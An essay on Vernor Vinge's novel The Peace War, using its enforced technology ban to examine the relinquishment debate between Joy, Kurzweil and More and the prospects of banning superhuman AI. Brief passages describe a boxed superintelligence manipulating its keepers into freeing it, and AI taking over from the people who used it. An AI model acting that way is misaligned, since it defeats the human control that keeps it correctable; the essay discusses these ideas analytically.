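# Vernor Vinge's The Peace War and the enforcement of a ban on dangerous technology

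## The novel and the idea of giving up a technology

*The Peace War* is a 1984 science fiction novel by the American writer Vernor Vinge. In it, a group from an American weapons laboratory uses an unbeatable device to disarm every government on Earth, then spends fifty years preventing anyone from developing technology it considers dangerous. The book is an adventure story, and reviewers have mostly treated it as one, but it also depicts in detail a worldwide ban on research and the people who enforce it. This makes it relevant to readers who think some research should stop or who fear what stopping it would take, even if they have no interest in force fields.

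Vinge (1944–2024) trained as a mathematician. He received his doctorate from the University of California, San Diego, in 1971 and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time. According to his entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, *True Names* (1981), a novella with an early version of cyberspace, first firmly established his reputation. Outside science fiction he is best known for a 1993 essay, published nine years after *The Peace War*, on the "technological singularity", the idea that creating intelligence greater than our own would bring change too fast for anyone to foresee.

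The magazine *Analog* serialized the novel from May to August 1984, and Bluejay Books published it in hardback that August. It was one of five finalists for the 1985 Hugo Award for best novel and lost to William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. Vinge returned to the same future in a novella, "The Ungoverned", and a second novel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986).

Critics liked the book but did not find it profound. Kirkus Reviews (1984) called the plotting "more or less standard" and the narration "flabby in places", but found a fair amount of excitement in it. Fantasy Book Cafe's *The Peace War* (2008) gave it 7.5 out of 10 and likened much of it to a weaker episode of *Star Trek*, in which two sides race to find the right technical trick. These reviews judge a novel, not an argument, but they are relevant to anyone drawing lessons from the story, because Vinge wrote it for pace and some of what happens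 to the ban is there to serve the plot.

### The story

In the late 1990s Paul Hoehler, a researcher at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, discovers how to make a "bobble", a perfectly spherical, mirrored, impenetrable enclosure that everyone takes for a force field. His superiors take the invention from him. They use the bobbler, the machine that generates bobbles, to enclose the world's weapons and military bases, and sometimes a whole city or government. After a short war, the victors rule the world as the Peace Authority, and everybody presumes that the people inside the bobbles are dead. Plagues and widespread sterility follow.

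The main story takes place in 2048. Vinge (2019) writes in the first chapters of *Der Friedenskrieg*, the novel's revised German edition, that two-thirds of the country's people are over fifty and that a county of seven thousand counts as flourishing. Hoehler, now an old man, lives in the California hills under the name Paul Naismith. He supplies mathematical methods to the Tinkers, scattered inventors who secretly keep developing technology despite the Authority. He takes on an apprentice, Wili Wáchendon, a sickly, thieving runaway from Los Angeles who has just won a near-impossible game of orbital mechanics by working it out in his head.

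Meanwhile, a military spacecraft crashes in a forest. It carries Allison Parker, an Air Force captain whom Hoehler was courting before the Authority took power. Fifty years earlier, she spotted a reactor at Livermore that was on none of her lists during a reconnaissance mission, and a bobble closed around her on the flight home. She has not aged since. Her return reveals that bobbles eventually burst and that they are regions where time stands still, not force fields. Naismith and Wili build a bobbler that needs far less power than the Authority's and use it to lead the revolt that ends the Authority's rule.

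Fantasy Book Cafe describes the Authority's main concern as ensuring that humanity can never again destroy itself. The ban also keeps anybody else from building a bobbler, so it is hard to separate the world's safety from that of its rulers. According to Kirkus Reviews, the Authority forbids "high-energy devices and biological research". That list does not include artificial intelligence, and computing is what the Tinkers do best. Electronic games are sold openly in the market where Naismith finds Wili.

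The Peace War is a Cold War book, and it reflects that era's fear that people might use physics and germs as weapons. Fantasy Book Cafe's reviewer pictured Naismith as J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the making of the first atomic bombs, surviving for fifty years after a third world war and trying to undo his work. The comparison is a good one, and Oppenheimer also comes up in the debate that gave the Authority's policy its usual name.

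### Relinquishment

Relinquishing a technology here means deliberately giving up its development because one judges it too dangerous. The word became current in 2000, sixteen years after the novel, through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April issue of the magazine *Wired*. Its author, Bill Joy, was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the building of machines and materials atom by atom) and robotics, in which Joy included machines as intelligent as people. He thought such machines might be possible by 2030.

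Joy based his case on how the new fields differ from the weapons of the twentieth century. To build a nuclear bomb, a state needed rare raw materials, closely guarded information and large installations. He argued that the new fields would need none of these, and that knowledge alone would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a self-replicating machine could also multiply after its maker had lost control of it.

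Joy rejected the other ways of avoiding the danger. He argued that emigration into space would leave most people behind, and that the danger might well follow those who left. He thought defensive shields would come too late or do as much harm as the things they guarded against. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose books had made nanotechnology famous, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines, but Joy replied that nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere itself. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

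Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them because it reasoned that they would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. The precedent is real but limited, mostly for reasons Joy gave himself. Governments were giving up weapons, whereas he was asking companies to give up products. He also noted that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that the forbidden work has stopped. In 1945, civilian and military nuclear work were reasonably separable, and radioactivity revealed bomb tests. Forbidden and legitimate work are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

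Joy therefore expected that giving up a technology would require inspections like those for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He wanted new protections for trade secrets, so that companies could tolerate inspection, and an oath for scientists and engineers, who would have to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom of action. He wrote very little about what should happen to those who continued to resist.

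One episode in Joy's essay resembles Vinge's plot. After the Second World War, Oppenheimer helped to write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan under which nations would have handed their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy counted this as a form of relinquishment and quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who admired the plan because it would have prevented a secret arms race "without resorting to armed world government". A version of it, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations in June 1946 but was never adopted. In Vinge's novel, the laboratory staff have a better weapon and use it to impose an armed world government at once.

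### Two replies to Joy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil first set Joy worrying, in a hotel bar in 1998. He agreed that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed with Joy's remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) took relinquishment to mean "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research", which is broader than Joy's own words require, and asked at what level anyone should practise relinquishment.

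Kurzweil distinguished three levels of giving up technology. The first was to give up all modern technology, as the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski had demanded, which Kurzweil thought neither desirable nor feasible. The second was to give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He thought this untenable too, because the general trend towards smaller devices was leading to nanotechnology, and countless groups were working on it for different purposes, so no one could cancel it as a single project. He also thought the benefits were too entangled with the risks, since a halt to bioengineering would stop cancer treatments as well as engineered plagues. A broad ban, he argued, would drive the work underground rather than stop it, and leave the expertise to "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists.

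Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous designs but keep the field. His main example was a proposal by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. Under a scheme by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, and whoever ran the server could refuse to send them. To supplement researchers' own restraint, Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences, and computer-assisted police surveillance.

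The two men disagreed less than their titles suggest, as Kurzweil acknowledged when he said they differed over how finely to draw the line. His argument about the underground bears most directly on *The Peace War*. The Tinkers are such an underground, and they do carry on, but Vinge makes them the heroes. Whether a ban leaves the forbidden knowledge with terrorists or with tolerant, inventive tradespeople depends on who is willing to break it, and neither a novel nor a short polemic can settle that in advance.

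The other reply, by the philosopher Max More, was far less friendly. Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) attacked Joy's proposal as both unworkable and unethical. The institute was a think tank for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. More published the reply on 7 May 2000, some months before Kurzweil's essay appeared in print, but he already credited his first objection to Kurzweil.

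More thought relinquishment was unworkable because it assumed an agreement that would never come. He argued that six billion people would not renounce technologies that promised them wealth, medicine and military strength. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping every company and hidden group from doing work that is less frightening and harder to detect. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He also objected that the policy would in practice bring authoritarian control and still fail in its purpose, but he left that argument for another occasion. *The Peace War* illustrates this last objection almost point by point.

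He made two ethical arguments against relinquishment. The first was about consequences. If only the conscientious gave up a technology, the ruthless would have it to themselves, so a partial ban would be worse than none, and open societies should hurry to develop the technology first. A ban would also leave billions of sick people without cures. The second argument is more fundamental, because no evidence about risk could answer it. More wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for someone who values the free search for knowledge. Few people who worry about extinction will accept this, but the argument from consequences does not depend on it.

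More also found a weakness in Kurzweil's compromise. Careless or hostile developers would refuse to follow even a fine-grained ban, so it could only work piecemeal. This seems right. A narrower ban gives up less and is easier to follow, but it still has to reach the people who do not want to obey. Joy hoped to reach them through shared values and inspections, and Kurzweil through professional ethics backed by regulators and the police, but More did not think anyone could reach them all.

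The argument went on for some years. Kurzweil's website republished both replies in 2001, and Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, carried a shorter version of Kurzweil's. In April 2003 he testified before a committee of the US House of Representatives that was considering a bill on nanotechnology research, and he called the continued pursuit of knowledge a moral imperative (Kurzweil 2003, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*).

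Two of the novels that Joy mentioned in his essay are about catastrophes. In Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, a biologist releases an engineered disease, and in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*, a new form of ice freezes the oceans. *The Peace War* is about the remedy, relinquishment imposed by monitoring and force on people who have not agreed to it. Joy approached this kind of enforcement reluctantly, and More dismissed it in a sentence. Vinge gives his enforcers advantages that no real government has had. Only they have a weapon that no one can counter, and no rival state is left to shelter those who break the rules. If a worldwide ban on a technology cannot last under those conditions, its defenders need to explain why it would last under worse ones. If it can, they still need to say whether anyone should want it, given what it does to the people who have to live under it.

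## How the Peace Authority imposes its ban, and how the ban fails

The takeover in *The Peace War* begins with a false alarm. In the prologue, detectors at Livermore register explosions, and American generals and politicians conclude that the Soviet Union is planning an attack. Allison Parker sees no preparations for one on her flight, but beside the unlisted reactor she finds a group of underground spheres that her instruments cannot penetrate. Vinge also mentions that the faulty detectors belong to the same project Hoehler has been complaining about. He does not say that the laboratory's managers faked the alarm, but they had the weapon ready, and the alarm came from their own detectors.

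The bobbler suits a coup because it needs no army and, according to a review on the blog Minor Thoughts, can project a bobble almost anywhere. The forces left outside the bobbles lost touch with their commanders and with one another, so the war was short. In a passage of the novel quoted in David Switzer's (2014) review, the conspirators enclosed a nuclear missile in a bobble as it flew over the Arctic. The sphere kept falling and landed near the missile's target, the missile fields at Tucson. At Vandenberg, the Air Force base in California, the conspirators left a mirrored dome at least twenty kilometres across. Farmers there are said to plan their fields around the sunlight it reflects, and the nearby market sells home-grown bananas and cacao.

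Once in power, the Authority kept order with the same machine. Anyone who defied it risked being enclosed in a bobble, which everyone believed was fatal because the people inside would have no air or sunlight.

### What the Authority forbids, and why

Readers of the novel disagree about how much the Authority forbids. According to the blog Patterns in Randomness (2026), it outlaws all technological progress. BigEnk, who reviewed the book on the site Worlds Without End in 2025, says it bans every kind of technological research and fabrication. The Kirkus reviewer lists only high-energy devices and biological research. Zach, in a 2012 Goodreads review, also says the Authority bans high-energy technology or keeps it for itself, which rules out cars, jets and diesel tractors, while computers keep getting smaller and more efficient. Another reader, kundor, says in *A review by kundor* that the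 Authority acts against energy generation, moving machines and governments.

The novel's opening chapters support the shorter list. The first follows a deputy, Miguel Rosas, on his rounds of a shopping centre where the Tinkers have a mall of their own. Some sellers have holographic screens, and a stallkeeper who loses a bet complains to Rosas that the winner must be carrying a hidden processor. The stallkeeper thinks this is cheating, but it does not occur to him that owning a processor might be a crime. The sheriff, who once urged Rosas to take up a technical trade, has an office full of monitors and makes video calls to Los Angeles over optical fibre, using compression methods that Naismith devised. The customers, however, come to market by horse and wagon.

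Rosas and the sheriff work for a private police company, so their tolerance does not amount to the Authority's permission. But all this goes on beside a highway that the Authority's own freighters use, and a regime that had outlawed electronics could hardly have missed it. The Authority evidently tolerates computing, at least in central California. Accounts of a broader ban also have some support, since the Tinkers hide their best work, and Rosas believes that Naismith has made inventions nobody else will see for years. Tropedia's *Across Realtime*, a fan encyclopedia's page on the series, may explain the confusion, because it describes a ban on any progress that might threaten the Authority's superiority. Such a ban has no fixed list of technologies, and its scope depends on what the rulers have learned to fear.

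The Authority's public reason for the ban is that industrial civilization led to nuclear war. Tropedia classes the Authority's leader, Hamilton Avery, as a well-intentioned extremist, so at least some of the Peacers appear to believe this. Its private reason is to remain the only group with a bobbler. BigEnk puts the energy needed for a bobble in the gigajoules, and one gigajoule is roughly the energy in thirty litres of petrol. That is little for an industrial country but a lot for a village with solar panels and horses. The original machine is also bulky and cannot make a bobble much smaller than a house, so whoever controls concentrated energy controls who can build a bobbler.

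The two reasons overlap, because a society without heavy industry can build neither hydrogen bombs nor bobblers. But the Authority also forbids farmers to own tractors, which don't threaten humanity's survival, while it sends a huge diesel truck down the coast with liquefied gas for its enclave in Los Angeles. Fear of a rival bobbler explains this better than fear of another nuclear war, if the Authority would rather deny everyone fuel than find out what each person means to do with it. The ban on biology fits the public reason much better, given what happened in the years after the takeover.

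### What the Authority can see

The regime that enforces the ban has a surprisingly thin administration. It lives in fortified enclaves, with one director in charge of Europe and Africa and another in charge of Asia, an arrangement Mark Pantoja found absurd in a 2013 Goodreads review. Richard, who reviewed the book on the same site in 2010, attributed the thin administration to the death toll, which left the new rulers no chance to set up a full one. He wrote that they controlled some regions closely and left others, including the central Californian coast, more or less alone.

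The Authority can easily see engines, power stations and armies because they are large or hot or need deliveries of fuel. Naismith trades in algorithms, which have none of these features. He is so well known that Tinkers from Norcross, Georgia, to Beijing gladly supply him with first-rate hearing aids and other prostheses, yet in fifty years the Authority has not caught him. To learn what such people are doing, it has to get somebody inside. Its agent Della Lu infiltrates the Tinkers and pressures Rosas into betraying his friends. Several Goodreads reviewers thought this the least believable part of the plot. They may be right about Rosas's motives, but the Authority's need for an informer is believable, since it can't detect mathematical work by monitoring fuel.

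The Authority had also got rid of the people who might have helped it enforce the ban. A world authority that wants to stop a line of research can use national governments' police, tax inspectors and licensing offices, but the Peacers allowed only weak governments, and in some places none. Stoddard's essay for the Libertarian Futurist Society, *Advanced technology, global politics, monopoly power and a struggle for liberty*, describes central California under the Authority as a market-oriented and anarchistic society. The sheriff there works for some four thousand paying customers, none of whom hire him to look for inventors. kundor goes further and argues that the Tinkers can invent things and band together against the Authority more effectively than they could have under a government. The Peacers disarmed the states because states made war, but this also deprived them of the means of knowing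 what went on in most of the world.

The novel shows relatively little punishment. The German edition's publisher describes the Authority as simply shutting its political opponents up in bobbles. It also has troops, whom Tropedia calls a "Technology Gestapo". But Lior, a 2018 Goodreads reviewer, noticed that few scenes show the regime actively oppressing anyone, and that readers mostly see what the takeover left behind. A bobble is a clumsy penalty for a small offence because it takes a great deal of energy, encloses at least a house, and can't be undone by its makers. Those are good reasons to make frequent threats but seldom carry them out, and a government in that position will leave many small breaches unpunished.

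### What the ban costs, and what the plagues cost

By 2048 most of humanity is dead. BigEnk speaks of billions killed, and Zach of only a few million people left on Earth. Most of the dead were victims of plagues, not of the ban or the fighting. Vinge shows the plagues' effects through Rosas, whose twin sisters died before they were twenty and never looked older than ten. Wili has the same stunted build, and the sheriff guesses that he is about fifteen although he could pass for ten. Children have become so rare and precious that men of Naismith's generation can hardly bring themselves to hurt one, even one with a knife.

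Who released the plagues is disputed. BigEnk leaves open whether it was the Authority itself or a group of rebel bioengineers. Rosas believes he knows who was responsible but never speaks of it. According to Pantoja, this knowledge, which came from his father, finally makes him cooperate with Lu. The answer matters a great deal in judging the regime. If the Peacers released the plagues, they killed most of the human race in order to save it. If their enemies did, the ban on biological research was a reasonable response to the worst thing anyone had ever done with biology.

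Either way, the ban does its own harm, which is smaller and lasts longer. People travel and haul goods by horse, and without tractors they need more workers to grow the same food. *Bobble Warfare* (couchtomoon, 2015) lists prohibited medicine and limited basic supplies among the features of the Authority's world. The loss of medicine is the most serious harm. The ban on biology stops anyone from looking for a cure for the plague's survivors, and children like Rosas's sisters went on dying decades after the takeover. Even if the Peacers had no part in the plagues, they bear some responsibility for those later deaths.

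It is harder to tell whether the ban caused the local lords and the poverty around them. In Los Angeles, Vinge describes hilltop villas with electric fences and machine-gun nests, small fires among miles of ruins below, and the lit towers of the Authority's enclave in the middle. Aztlán, the state that rules there, spends heavily on keeping its labourers from leaving. A short way up the coast, the people of Santa Ynez hire their own police and settle disputes by threatening to sue. A labour agent there complains that his workers can quit whenever they like and are always moving in search of better pay. Both places live under the same ban, so the ban cannot explain the difference. The misery of Los Angeles owes more to the collapse of the old governments and to whoever seized the land afterwards. The Peacers caused that collapse, but it came from their coup, and a ban introduced in some other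 way might have avoided it.

The ban also did some good, if peace is judged separately from how the Authority obtained it. According to Minor Thoughts, the world of 2048 has been at peace for as long as most people can remember. Bandits and stray soldiers troubled the Californian hills in the early years, when weapons were everywhere, but there are far fewer of them now.

### How the Authority falls

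The Peacers never understood their own weapon. Time stops inside a bobble, but they believed, in the words Switzer quotes, that bobbles were "partitions, separating the in- and outside of their surfaces into distinct universes", which only gravity could cross. So they thought the warhead at Tucson had exploded harmlessly in a universe of its own, when it had not exploded. The earliest bobbles lasted about fifty years, and at first nobody could tell when a given one would burst.

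Parker's spacecraft was among the first to come out. A forest had grown over the sphere, and when the surface vanished, the trees fell in on the crew and killed the commander. Parker climbed out with the data from her flight still strapped to her belt, including her readings of the Livermore reactor. The Authority had assumed that whatever it put in a bobble was gone for good, and its whole position depended on that. Now it had to expect its opponents from the 1990s to return, unaware that they had lost and with their armies and missiles in working order.

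The fifty-year timing is the most artificial cause of the Peace Authority's fall, because Vinge chose the number and a different one would have given the Peacers another century. It is more believable that nobody on their side had worked out what a bobble was, since they had taken the invention from the man who understood it best and then spent five decades discouraging curiosity about dangerous physics.

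The second assumption to fail was that people without energy would stay weak. The limits on fuel did hold, as far as anyone can tell, but they changed what inventors worked on. The Tinkers could not build bigger machines, so they built cleverer ones that used very little power. By the time of the revolt, they had guided bullets that could be fired blindly in roughly the right direction and find their own targets. Wili learned to link his mind directly to computers, and Kirkus Reviews notes that he was soon subverting the Authority's communications. The Peacers had kept their trucks and power stations, so they had less need to be clever, and their subjects overtook them in the one field they had left open.

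Naismith and Wili then use that lead against the ban itself. The Authority had expected any rival bobbler to be a copy of its own, and it had treated energy as a choke point, an input that a forbidden activity needs and that an enforcer can watch or withhold. This works only as long as the activity needs the input, and the new bobbler can run without the kind of energy supply the Authority polices. It is also a better weapon, because it can make bobbles of any size, while the Authority's machine makes only large ones, and its users can decide how long each bobble will last.

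In the novel, the ban's failure depends on a single old genius, Naismith, and the prodigy he happens to meet at a market stall. Rosas fears that progress in the region will go backwards when Naismith dies. But Naismith had half a century to succeed and correspondents on at least two continents, and the Authority needed all of them to fail for as long as it meant to rule.

The last assumption was that nobody could attack the Authority's means of enforcement. The old bobbler uses so much power that it depends on large generators, which stay in one place. This need for energy had kept the weapon out of other people's hands, but it also gave the rebels fixed targets. They set out to enclose the generators in bobbles of their own, because without that power the Authority could make no more bobbles, and it had no other weapon that could keep the world under control.

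## What Vinge and his readers have taken the story to show

After the revolt, the rebels discuss what should replace the Peace Authority, and Allison Parker hopes for a government like that of the twentieth-century United States. Readers who had enjoyed the book as an attack on government felt cheated. In *Put government in a museum*, a review for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, Victoria Varga (1987) called the scene a "monumental disappointment" and wrote that she had expected better of the characters.

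Vinge replied in the same newsletter that autumn. In *Vinge explains The Peace War ending* (1987), he pointed out that Parker had, by her own reckoning, been an Air Force officer until a few weeks earlier, and that she had spent her time in the future in hiding. She had no first-hand knowledge of the stateless societies she was judging, and he had meant her opinion as "a 20th century liberal assessment". Vinge himself took seriously the idea of anarcho-capitalism, a stateless society in which private firms sell protection and settle disputes. He wrote that many of his contemporaries thought such a society could not be stable, much as a thirteenth-century Norman would have thought about democracy. He had wanted to set out their arguments "and then step on them", but he left the rebuttal for another story and apologized to readers for the disappointment.

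That story is "The Ungoverned" (1985), which takes place some decades after the Authority's fall. The Republic of New Mexico, one of several states on the territory of the old United States, invades Kansas, which has no government, but fails to conquer it. Michael Grossberg writes in *Smart self-defense in anarcho-capitalist society* that the invaders blunder because they don't understand how different Kansas is from their own country. An insurance agent tries to limit the damage because his company will have to pay for it. The invaders also face a farmer, Jake Schwartz, who has spent three years collecting weapons, including illegal nuclear weapons, according to TV Tropes' *The Ungoverned*.

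Schwartz matters more than Parker to the question of banning a technology. The Peacers had justified their rule by the danger of nuclear war, and a few decades after their fall Schwartz, a private citizen, has nuclear weapons on his farm. Vinge makes him a problem for the invaders. Joy later based his case for relinquishment on the fear of individuals with that kind of power.

Vinge told the newsletter Prometheus in 1999 that he found anarcho-capitalism less plausible in chaotic or violent surroundings, and more feasible where people had advanced technology and were not close to death every day. He put an invasion into "The Ungoverned" because he wanted action, but he expected life in such a society would normally be sedate. The good outcome in Kansas therefore depends partly on the decades of recovery between the two stories, and it gives little evidence of what would happen if an enforcer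 fell during a disaster.

### Vinge's argument against banning superhuman AI

Vinge discussed whether a ban on technology can work in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and asked whether anyone could avoid it. He allowed that the singularity might prove impossible if brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed, but wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

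His reason was that all advances in automation bring such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage over competitors that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. The fictional ban he mentioned here was the one on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, not the one in *The Peace War*.

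Vinge used the same reasoning against two kinds of safeguard for superhuman machines. He argued that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous model. Locking the machine up would fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that set it free.

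Vinge's argument is weakest for the final step, building an ultraintelligent machine, because an advantage is worth racing for only if the winner can keep it. He wrote in the same essay that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed this would have little reason to want to be first. The argument is stronger for the earlier steps, because each is useful in itself and nobody knows in advance which is the last safe one.

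Vinge also described ways to superhuman intelligence that a ban on AI might miss. People could connect themselves so closely to computers that the combination was smarter than any human, or large networks and their users might "wake up" together. He observed that much of this work was already under way, often by people who did not recognize that it could lead to superhuman intelligence. He had given an example in *The Peace War*, where Wili links his mind to computers under a regime that watches for engines and power stations.

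The novel and the essay describe different ways a ban can fail. In the essay, it fails because rivals, above all rival states, each fear that another will go ahead. In the novel, the Peace Authority has disarmed all the states, so nobody can defect from an agreement or win an arms race. Its ban fails because some of the people it rules like inventing things, can sell what they invent and eventually want to be free. The novel should therefore worry anyone who accepts Vinge's argument about rivalry but still thinks a world government would solve the problem.

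### Inventors, bureaucrats and laboratories

The economist Noah Smith read the novel as a theory of progress in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, written the day after Vinge's death in March 2024. In his reading, bureaucrats try to stifle innovation, but talented people build new technology in their garages anyway. He had once joked that the book was "Real Business Cycles: The Novel". Real business cycle theory explains booms and slumps by changes in technology, without asking what produces those changes. Smith considered this a very 1980s view, suited to a time when Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak were heroes.

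Smith also thought Vinge had outgrown it. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), brilliant inventors still appear, but they need money and support from the military. In *Rainbows End* (2006), the armed forces protect peaceful progress from terrorists with advanced technology. If Smith is right, *The Peace War* is a poor guide to what Vinge came to believe about governments and dangerous inventions, since by 2006 he was writing about enforcers with some sympathy.

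A reviewer for the website The Alexandrian, who read all of Vinge's published fiction, found in it the more general claim that sufficiently advanced technology inevitably breaks down central authority. On this view, the Peacers suppress technology in a last desperate attempt to hold on to power. By the second novel, *Marooned in Realtime*, a single person can be a whole economy and has no use for a government. If the claim is right, the Authority would eventually have fallen even without the particular mistakes that brought it down.

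In a 2025 comment on LessWrong, an online forum where members have long discussed the dangers of AI, Mitchell Porter replied to someone who feared that a small group with obedient AI might kill everybody else. Porter brought up the Peacers, "at least as a curiosity", as an example of people with a motive for going to extremes. They believe that they must be supreme and must do whatever keeps them supreme, because the alternative is worse. Porter doubted that the leaders of a great power would exterminate the rest of humanity. He thought it somewhat more likely that, if they had a decisive lead, they would permanently strip other nations of high technology. He also noted that in the novel a laboratory takes over the world, not the American government, and he compared its staff to the circle around the head of an AI company.

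Porter then gave reasons to doubt his own comparison. No country in history has had a lead like the Peacers', since a rival has always been close behind. AI might give a country such a lead, but he thought it would not last, because AI would soon become superintelligent and rule in place of the people who had used it. This is an important difference from the novel, where the Peacers misunderstand the bobbler, but it has no aims of its own and cannot take over from them.

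Web searches that pair the novel with AI bans, moratoriums and relinquishment turn up no other direct use of it in the debate about AI, though there may be more in academic papers or the news. That leaves only a forum comment by Porter, who was not arguing for or against a ban. The 1993 essay has had more direct use. *Deep Dive*, an online commentary on the essay, quotes its passage about competitive advantage and calls it "spot on" for the present race between countries.

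### Can a ban last?

The first lesson that readers might draw from the story is that no ban of this kind can last. As an argument it runs as follows:

1. The Peace Authority had an unbeatable weapon and no rival states, so it was in a better position than any real enforcer would be.
2. Its ban failed anyway, because inventors it could not see found a way round it.
3. A real ban on a technology that people want would therefore fail too, and probably sooner.

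The Authority had more force than real governments would have even if they acted together, but much less information, because the states that kept records were gone. Whether force or information matters more for a ban depends on how hard the forbidden work is to find, which varies by technology.

Vinge invented the failure as well as its timing. If he had decided that every bobbler needs a power station, the Tinkers could have gone on inventing for another century and still lost. He had also arranged the outcome in an early story, "Conquest by Default", where umpires keep a stateless alien society stable by breaking up any group that grows too powerful. He told Prometheus in 1999 that the umpires were "magic" and that he had thought them implausible even when he wrote the story. A reader should be just as wary of invented physics that brings down a world government when the plot needs it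 to.

A novel can still show a gap in a plan. The gap here is that people who are short of an input may learn to do without it, which does not depend on Vinge's physics. But one imagined case cannot show how often that happens.

The ban also lasted fifty years, which makes it odd to call it a plain failure. It failed if the purpose was to keep anyone else from ever having a bobbler, but fifty years is a long time if the purpose was delay. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, and a fifty-year ban starting that year would have run until 2043. The Peacers gained little from their fifty years because they spent them guarding a machine they did not understand.

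Vinge made a better argument for the same conclusion in the 1999 interview, one that doesn't depend on bobbles. He was inclined to think that if technology stopped improving, even a very pleasant society might be hard to keep going indefinitely, and there would be crashes from time to time, though he hoped he was wrong. He was thinking of computer hardware reaching its limits, but a successful ban would leave people in much the same position.

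### Does the enforcer become a tyrant?

The other lesson concerns the people in charge, and More had already reached it without the novel when he warned of authoritarian control:

1. An enforcer that can stop everyone on Earth from developing a technology must be stronger than everyone else.
2. Nobody can then remove it or hold it to its original purpose.
3. Sooner or later it will use the ban to protect its own position.
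4. Whoever enforces a worldwide ban will therefore end up as a tyrant.

The Peacers' behaviour fits the third step well, since they deny farmers tractors but run diesel trucks themselves. But they seize power first and impose the ban afterwards, so enforcing it is not what makes them tyrants. Vinge never shows an agency like the one the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed, which governments would create by agreement and could abolish. The argument may also apply to such an agency, but it would need support from outside the novel, particularly for the claim that nobody could remove the agency.

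Vinge also chose which characters readers would like. Wolfgang Wopperer, in *A love letter to libertarian hackerdom*, enjoyed the book but complained that good and evil are a little too easy to tell apart, with individuals and hackers on one side and state authority and bureaucrats on the other. kundor compared it with James Blish's novel *They Shall Have Stars*, in which scientists working for government contractors also develop a technology in secret and use it to overthrow the order of nation states, but Blish presents this as a good thing. Because the two novelists judge nearly the same coup so differently, readers should examine the reasons for either judgement before adopting it.

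kundor's own verdict on the Peacers was mixed. They were evil to start the war, but by destroying the nation states they made room for the ungoverned, who live better than their governed neighbours. Vinge may have thought something similar. For anyone hoping to defend an enforced ban this is little comfort, because the benefit came from what the Peacers destroyed and from the places they neglected.

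The world tyranny in *The Peace War* does not last, which weakens the story's warning in one respect, because a common fear about such a tyranny is that it would be permanent. "A tyranny's hard to sustain too," Vinge said in 1999. An enforcer that is bound to fall does less lasting harm than one that can rule for ever, though the difference may matter little to people who live under it their whole lives.

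### The empty Earth

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) makes the Peacers' defeat look less like a happy ending. After their fall, technology advances ever faster, and people routinely use bobbles for storage, protection and travel into the future. Then, in the twenty-third century, everyone outside a bobble disappears. People whose bobbles burst after that find the cities in ruins, and fifty million years later a few hundred of them are trying to rebuild civilization.

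Vinge doesn't settle why humanity vanished. His characters suggest an alien attack, among other things, but the explanation with the most support is that humanity became so intelligent that it left for some other kind of existence. Della Lu, once the Authority's spy, has spent thousands of years exploring the galaxy and has found two other civilizations that vanished in a similar way, but she has no proof of why they did.

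Critics differ over how far the novel leaves humanity's disappearance unexplained. The novelist Jo Walton, in Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), simply wrote that everyone disappeared in a Singularity. The *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a 2013 academic book on science fiction and technology, describes the novel as dismissing the rival theories one by one until only transcendence remains. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction likewise says that an evolving humanity left the Earth behind. Kirkus Reviews also used the word "Singularity", but called the disappearance inexplicable. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay, seems closest to the text in saying that Vinge appears to favour transcendence but never states it outright.

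If he left it open, the two novels together allow a kinder judgement of the Peace Authority. Humanity was poor and sick under its rule but survived, and had disappeared about two centuries after the ban ended. If those people died, the Peacers were right that unrestrained technology would destroy the species, even if they were wrong about which technology. This is an inference from the plots of the two books, and none of these critics makes it. The closest comment is a remark on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, that *The Peace War* shows a world in which the Singularity "has been postponed". That describes the ban as a delay without judging whether the delay was worthwhile.

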